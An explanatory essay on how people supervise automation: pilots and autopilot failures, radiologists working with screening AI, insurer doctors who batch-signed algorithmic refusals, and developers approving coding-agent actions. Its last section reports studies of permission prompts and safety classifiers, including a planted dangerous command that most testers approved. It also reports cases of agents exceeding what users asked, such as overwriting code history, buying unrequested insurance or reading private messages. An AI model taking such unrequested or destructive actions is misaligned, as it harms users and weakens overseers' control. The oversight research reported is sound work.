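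About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but less able pilots may also be less attentive. The study had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much automation had weakened them. Later research on endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel, has raised similar worries about AI.

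### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed on June 1, 2009, in a sequence that began with an airspeed failure much like the one in the simulator. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in their 2012 final report.

At about 2 a.m. the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one at the controls was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while his colleague had 4,479. The younger man had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 18 takeoffs and 16 landings, the parts of a flight that pilots most often fly by hand.

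**At 2:10:05**, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the computers were receiving contradictory speeds. The flight controls also changed to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall. The pilots took over an aircraft flying level at about 35,000 feet, close to the highest it could fly, and beginning to roll to the right. The backup mode still held the nose nearly level, so the pilots mainly had to correct the roll gently. Instead, the pilot flying moved his stick almost from one stop to the other and pulled the nose up sharply. His struggle with the roll resembled the overshooting that Bainbridge had described.

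At 2:10:16 the other pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He began to read out the messages on the display, but none was a warning that the airspeeds disagreed. Neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The other pilot then noticed that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the speed on the left-hand display was correct again.

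At 2:10:51, the stall warning came on and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the plane was going too fast, or that this aircraft could not stall. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The captain returned to a noisy cockpit at 2:11:42, with the aircraft back at 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, because the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the data it relied on. Later, when the pilot flying lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning came back, and at least twice he responded by pulling up. The copilots told the captain that they had tried everything. The BEA judged that by about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood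 the situation might have recovered.

**2:14:28.** The recordings end, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off.

The copilots had full power over the aircraft, since the engines and control surfaces responded to their commands. But they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They had no display of the angle at which the wings met the air, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his stick. They had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and about two minutes before recovery became doubtful.

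Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without crashing, so the accident does not show what usually happens when pilots have to take over from an autopilot. But those crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning, and none in the cases studied had carried out the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed. The BEA therefore thought that other pilots might repeat much of the copilots' behavior.

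On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight AF447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that inadequate pilot training was among the known risks they should have dealt with sooner. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's highest court and points out that the verdict contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions. If the verdict stands, the copilots will not have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

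### How aviation keeps pilots in practice

Airline pilots train in simulators regularly throughout their careers. Both copilots of Flight 447 had practiced an airspeed failure in a simulator a few months earlier, but the exercise included no warning messages, while the real failure set off a confusing series of them. They had practiced stalls only at low altitude and when they expected the warning. The BEA asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to require pilots to practice handling stalls by hand regularly, including at high altitude.

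In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a package of training rules that included recovery from full stalls. It estimated that the package would cost the industry $274 million to $354 million and bring $689 million in benefits. Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that it is hard to tell how many the training has prevented.

The FAA also urged airlines that year to let their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions are suitable. This is easy to do, but it may exercise the wrong skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot while leaving the flight director on. Casner and colleagues doubt that following the flight director's commands is enough to maintain even the skill of reading the instruments, and it gives little practice in navigation or diagnosis. Rules on recent experience have a similar gap.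 The more experienced copilot of Flight 447 had flown the outward leg to keep his license for the aircraft current, but landing in Rio gave him no practice in hand flying at 35,000 feet.

A second pilot can catch the first one's mistakes. On Flight 447 the second pilot noticed the climb, but he gave imprecise instructions and then went back to looking for the fault. The captain had not clearly told the two men who was in command, and the BEA found that Air France did not train copilots for that role.

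Pilots also have the authority to disconnect the automation, which helps only if they know what it is doing. Before the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018, Boeing had not told pilots about the software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Incident reports are supposed to reveal such problems before anyone dies. Air France, Airbus and the regulators had exchanged a lot of information about ice in airspeed probes, and Air France began fitting better probes two days before the crash. But they missed that crews kept failing to use the airspeed procedure, because none of the flights involved had strayed far from its path. Inspections were unlikely to reveal this either, because the authorities inspected about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year, and crews generally knew how to behave when an inspector was on board.

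### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, which would let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights. EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centers to study the idea through interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody could currently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots in the cockpit.

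In one simulated flight, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and didn't correct the mistake until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Pilots also watch each other's health. An earlier simulation suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and current sensors are less reliable than a pilot, especially when the problem is subtle. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask, and a sleeping pilot has to wake up first.

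Drowsiness after waking can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research, although the project's own experiment found no effect on how crews performed. Manufacturers also gave the researchers few details of their planned systems. Rutten and colleagues therefore leave open whether better technology could make these flights safe enough.

EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead, according to *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025). The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that automation can add to the safety that two pilots provide but cannot replace one of them. The federation's members have jobs at stake, but the study supports them on this point.

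In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old permission to fly some Cessna Citation jets with one pilot, which affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the permission's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). In Europe, EASA is preparing requirements for AI in aviation, including in cockpits (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

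### Is weaker skill a price worth paying?

Flying has become much safer as automation has grown. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Some loss of manual skill could be a reasonable price for even part of that improvement. Two numbers determine whether it is:

*crashes = handovers × share of handovers that the crew mishandles*

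A handover here means a failure that forces the crew to take over or crash. Suppose automation makes handovers ten times rarer but makes crews three times as likely to mishandle one. With invented figures, the result per million flights is:

| | Handovers | Share mishandled | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation, practiced crews | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Much automation, rusty crews | 10 | 3% | 0.3 |
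| Much automation, practiced crews | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

On these figures, automation is clearly worth adopting, even though each crew has become a worse backup. An airline that also pays for practice does better still, so airlines don't have to let their pilots' skills decline in order to automate.

It is unknown how much of the improvement is due to automation, because engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training improved over the same decades. Pilots also deal with many problems that never appear in accident statistics. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's ability to vary what they do is an "indispensable asset", without which few procedures or automated systems would work.

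A human backup is most useful when there is time to think. In the simulator, 15 of the 16 pilots eventually worked out that their airspeed readings were wrong, though usually after more than one stall warning. Bainbridge thought that failures leaving only a few seconds to respond needed an automatic response, whatever the expense, and that if this was impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

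A low crash rate is weak evidence that pilots can take over well when the automation fails. If the automation handed control to the pilot on 10 of every million flights, a pilot who made 15,000 flights in a career would have about a one in seven chance of ever having to take over. Most pilots and their airlines would never learn whether the pilots could have coped, unless someone switched off the automation in a simulator without warning and counted the mistakes.

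## Doctors who check a machine's findings or sign its decisions

Breast-screening programs find out within about two years which cancers their doctors missed, because the women fall ill and a cancer registry records it. Researchers can therefore measure how well people work with a reliable machine, which is hard to do from airlines' crash records. Some doctors at insurance companies sign refusals that software has prepared, and mistakes there are seldom discovered. Both jobs require a medical license, which, like an engineer's seal, makes a named professional answerable for the decision.

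### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

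In giving his advice, Hinton assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read scans well. But radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss the results with them and take tissue samples, and the number of scans has kept growing. So we can't judge how good the software is from radiologists' employment, which is also weak evidence of who controls a diagnosis. Trials in which radiologists and AI examine the same images provide better evidence.

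### The Swedish screening trial

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden compared this practice with a system in which AI decided how many radiologists should look. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group's images were handled:

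1. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but it hid these marks until the radiologist had read the images and switched them on.
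4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or took a difficult case to a meeting with a colleague. For the riskiest 1 percent, the instructions were to recall her unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

The radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which images to read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

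| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent less reading with AI and found 29 percent more cancers. They called back almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer, 772 with AI and 765 without.

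The fall from 93 to 82 in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer of these cancers to 18 percent more. The trial's main purpose was to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent, and this range does so.

The trial has not shown that AI saves lives, despite the higher share of cancers found. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Most of the 65 extra cancers probably had undiagnosed counterparts in the other group. Some of those would have appeared at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are least likely to spread, and most of the additional invasive cancers were small.

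The radiologists in the trial met all four conditions of control. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. They had the same images as the software, could overrule it, and formed a view before they saw its marks. An earlier report from the trial assumed that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds, which is a normal pace for people who do this every day. When the software failed on 342 examinations, radiologists read them in the usual way.

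However, the trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together, and was not designed to show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. If the AI gave a low score to a woman with cancer, only one radiologist read her images, and had already seen the score. To measure how often radiologists caught these mistakes, researchers would have to count the cancers among women with low scores and work out how many the single radiologist found.

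Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the software is easy to adopt, since in principle a region only has to connect it to its existing systems. But most readers in the trial were experienced, and the trial had a rule about when to look at the AI's marks. A hospital could install the same software without experienced readers or such a rule.

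### When the AI is wrong

A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues suggests why the order of reading might matter. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers showed each image with a suggested rating that they had chosen themselves but attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

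Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the machine's suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81 to 25 percent. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

Many of these readers followed the suggestion even though they could see the images, had time and were free to disagree. Most of the readers evidently had the knowledge they needed too, so this is a fairly pure case of automation bias.

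The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic. A system that was wrong on 12 of 40 images would be a poor one, no patient's health was at stake, and choosing the wrong category is not the same as missing a cancer. Only five of the participants were very experienced, and the result is old by the standards of AI. But better software doesn't obviously solve the problem, since reliability tends to strengthen the bias. Screening radiologists already spend their weeks reading hundreds of images, most of which show no cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out. Bainbridge's warning about people who watch for rare events applies to them with or without AI.

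### The Polish endoscopists

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Colonoscopy and breast screening are also the fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

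Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after.

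A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but deskilling is only one possible cause. The study had no comparison group of centers that never introduced AI. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, 734 of them with AI. In those 734, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. The doctors' own skill may have declined, with AI making up about half of the loss. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would produce the same pattern.

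Three months also seems a short time for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. If so, they might recover quickly with practice, as pilots are meant to in a simulator. A longer study that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI could distinguish these explanations.

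### Refusals in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to review such refusals. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to report on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, reviewed refusals for some common tests and procedures.

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each procedure, it lists the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If a claim gives a diagnosis that isn't listed for the procedure, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. According to the former employees, the medical directors saw no patient records and signed the refusals in batches. One said, "We literally click and submit", and estimated that signing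 50 took ten seconds.

The documents show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, about 24 times as many cases as a busy radiologist in the Swedish trial read in a year.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the patients whose claims Cigna refused. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test because he had bone pain, and the test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

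Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, said that it saved money by identifying claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that having doctors review each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". He has a point if the codes settle the matter, because a doctor who opened the file would add nothing. But in that case Cigna could have told patients that a computer had applied a rule, instead of putting a doctor's signature on a letter about medical necessity, which implies that a doctor has thought about the patient.

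### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and that nobody was denied care, because the reviews came after treatment. It later added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

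Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the refusal only if they agreed with it. It called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not offer another. Even by Cigna's account, the doctors mostly checked the same codes that the software had already compared.

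Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors kept this promise when they used the algorithm. Drozd disagreed, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

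Drozd clearly rejected nominal supervision in this ruling, but at a stage when he had to accept the patients' allegations as true. He also dismissed their direct claims for benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about the algorithm because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients often struggle to prove that an algorithm was involved.

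Another patient left the case on August 12, 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to file their argument for a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. The parties were sharing evidence with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The court had earlier set the California trial for November 2027, so it may be some time before a court establishes what the doctors did.

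### What differs besides the license

| | Radiologists in the Swedish trial | Doctors who signed PxDx refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Specialists, most of whom read thousands of mammograms a year | Licensed doctors who signed refusals for many kinds of test |
| Sight | Full images, the AI's score and later its marks | Codes and coverage policy, by Cigna's account; no patient records, by former employees' |
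| Power | Could clear or recall a woman against the AI's advice | Could decline to approve a refusal, by Cigna's account |
| Time | About 72 seconds, by the trial team's assumption | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes |

If the former employees are right, the doctors at Cigna saw too little of each case and had too little time to review it, so their knowledge and power could make little difference. A doctor who saw only a code for bone pain and a code for a vitamin D test could not tell that this patient needed the test, and could hardly have read more in 1.2 seconds.

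Money helps explain why Cigna had doctors sign refusals without examining the cases. According to former executives, a normal refusal, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, reviewing all 17,800 cases would have cost around $3.6 million, and Cigna would have lost money.

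Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Radiologists can be under pressure to work fast too, and many in the United States earn more if they read more scans. But a radiologist who misses a cancer may harm a patient and face a lawsuit, whereas wrongly refusing to cover a $350 test usually costs the insurer nothing unless the patient objects.

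Few patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal a PxDx refusal. If wrongly refused patients were no more likely to appeal than others, Cigna would never hear about 95 percent of its mistakes. Appeals are even rarer in some other plans. Rogin, a PBS journalist, cites federal data showing that patients appealed about 0.2 percent of 49 million refusals in 2021.

The appeals people make suggest that the lost information would be useful. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older and disabled Americans, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, according to figures cited in a congressional committee chair's letter to Cigna, which ProPublica reported on in 2023. This does not mean that 80 percent of all refusals were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. These were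 also not PxDx claims. In breast screening, doctors learn about their errors without anyone having to complain, because tissue samples show whether a recall was justified and the registry eventually reveals most of the cancers they missed.

### Laws that require a doctor's decision

California already allowed only licensed professionals who are competent to judge the clinical issues to refuse care on medical grounds. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that an AI tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. It also requires such tools to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, so a list that only matches codes would be hard to defend. A 2025 Texas law forbids reviewers to let an automated system make a refusal, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use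 independent medical judgment.

A US Senate committee's report added to the pressure for such laws. According to a summary by NFP, an insurance broker, the committee found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals of care after hospital stays.

These laws, especially Arizona's, are more specific than a rule that a doctor must sign. But none of the three sets a minimum review time or limits how many refusals a doctor may sign in a day. Such state rules also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and those employers' plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

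A rule that a doctor must make the decision is hard to enforce unless someone examines how the doctor makes it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before leaked documents showed how fast its doctors were signing. Regulators could require insurers to report how long doctors spend on each refusal, or have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, which would reveal errors that patients never appeal.

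The US government is testing AI review in traditional Medicare, its own insurance program for older and disabled people, which had rarely required advance approval. The planned six-year pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to review requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A physician who doesn't request approval beforehand faces a review before Medicare pays.

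WISeR gives its reviewers more information than PxDx apparently did, because physicians send in medical records to support their requests. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse a request, lets physicians resubmit as often as they like, and adjusts the companies' pay for the quality of their reviews. But Medicare also pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, and the clinicians who decide on refusals work for those companies.

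## Developers who approve a coding agent's actions

A developer who approves the wrong command may delete their own work, whereas a Cigna doctor who wrongly refused a claim usually lost nothing by it. Developers who use coding agents therefore have good reason to read what they approve, and they can refuse any request, but many seem to stop reading. Anthropic says the average user of Claude Code, its coding agent, spends 20 hours a week with it.

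### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent combines a language model with tools that can read files, edit them or run commands on a computer. When a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, for example, the model chooses a tool and writes out exactly what the tool should do. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times, until the model treats the job as finished or asks the developer a question.

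A permission prompt interrupts this cycle after the model has chosen an action and before the software carries it out. The developer sees the proposed action and can allow it once, allow all actions of that kind from then on, or refuse.

The developer often sees only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever setup.py contains. The prompt doesn't show the file's contents, so although the developer has time to think and the power to refuse, they know little about what the command will do.

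For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about approving a coding agent's actions and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike.

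Refusing an action gives developers less control than it seems, because an agent that cannot do one thing usually tries another. One interviewee refused several requests, then noticed that the agent had stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new method complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

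Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to be more careful when approving commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

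Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful either. Of this group, 70 percent said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish causation, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make developers read the prompts.

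### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records to see how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

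Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A developer who approves every action can reject a bad one before it runs and so seldom needs to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have learned when the agent needs attention and step in only then.

The figures are also consistent with users becoming less vigilant. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", although they grant the agent much more freedom. They leave 91 percent of turns uninterrupted, and when they have switched off approvals, they get no prompt that would give them another chance to catch a mistake. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. About a third supplied missing technical context or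 a correction, while 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 percent of turns.

Three in a hundred could be enough if the agent rarely goes wrong. The study does not show whether people interrupted the right turns, so we can't tell from it which reading is correct. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. It adds that Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so part of the change may be people adjusting a setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start.

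Interviews give some reason to doubt that developers watch agents closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. It found that they rarely followed an agent's work as it happened and noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a task taking unusually long. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also had less need to watch because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. But in the two 2026 surveys, more than half of the developers said they watched agents and stepped in when necessary.

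### The planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured the share of dangerous commands that people stop, which could not be measured from the usage records. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Each tester worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through the session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

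The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow an action, and it blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
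| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been little use even as a backup to the classifier, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands more quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

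The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A developer connected to a real customer database would probably check more carefully. But someone who uses an agent for 20 hours a week sees far more than 50 prompts, so the testers may have been more alert than ordinary users. Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier, and it chose which commands to plant. The 13.6 percent catch rate is therefore a poor estimate for any particular developer, but it would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

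Clearly dangerous commands should also be the easiest for a classifier to catch. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier had to infer what the user already knew, that this did not give Claude permission to overwrite the code's recorded history.

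People did much better in an independent experiment with simpler prompts. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreaching ones.

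Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved, and participants had only 18 prompts to answer. Objectionable requests were also common, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Going beyond a request isn't always dangerous, either. Only 4 of the 34 participants refused an unrequested call to the airport, while 27 refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were traveling. The 60 percent and 13.6 percent figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing. But Yan's result is evidence that people can make real decisions with a permission prompt when they understand it.

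Reducing the number of prompts did not help these participants. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked those seven 54 percent of the time. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information, and could choose to allow an action, forbid it or be asked. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times out of three.

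### Are plans easier to judge?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for a whole piece of work but only 3 percent of requests for single actions.

This difference could arise even if people examined plans and commands equally well. Suppose 40 out of 100 plans need a change, because the agent had to guess what the user wanted, but only 2 out of 100 commands do. A user with perfect judgment would then reject 40 percent of the plans and 2 percent of the commands. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started yet, and for many users it may be the normal way to ask for a revision.

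Plans do give people more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. The programmer who sent back the plan for moving customer records caught the mistake because the plan showed the order of the steps. With only a prompt to delete the old records, the programmer would have had to remember whether the check had already happened.

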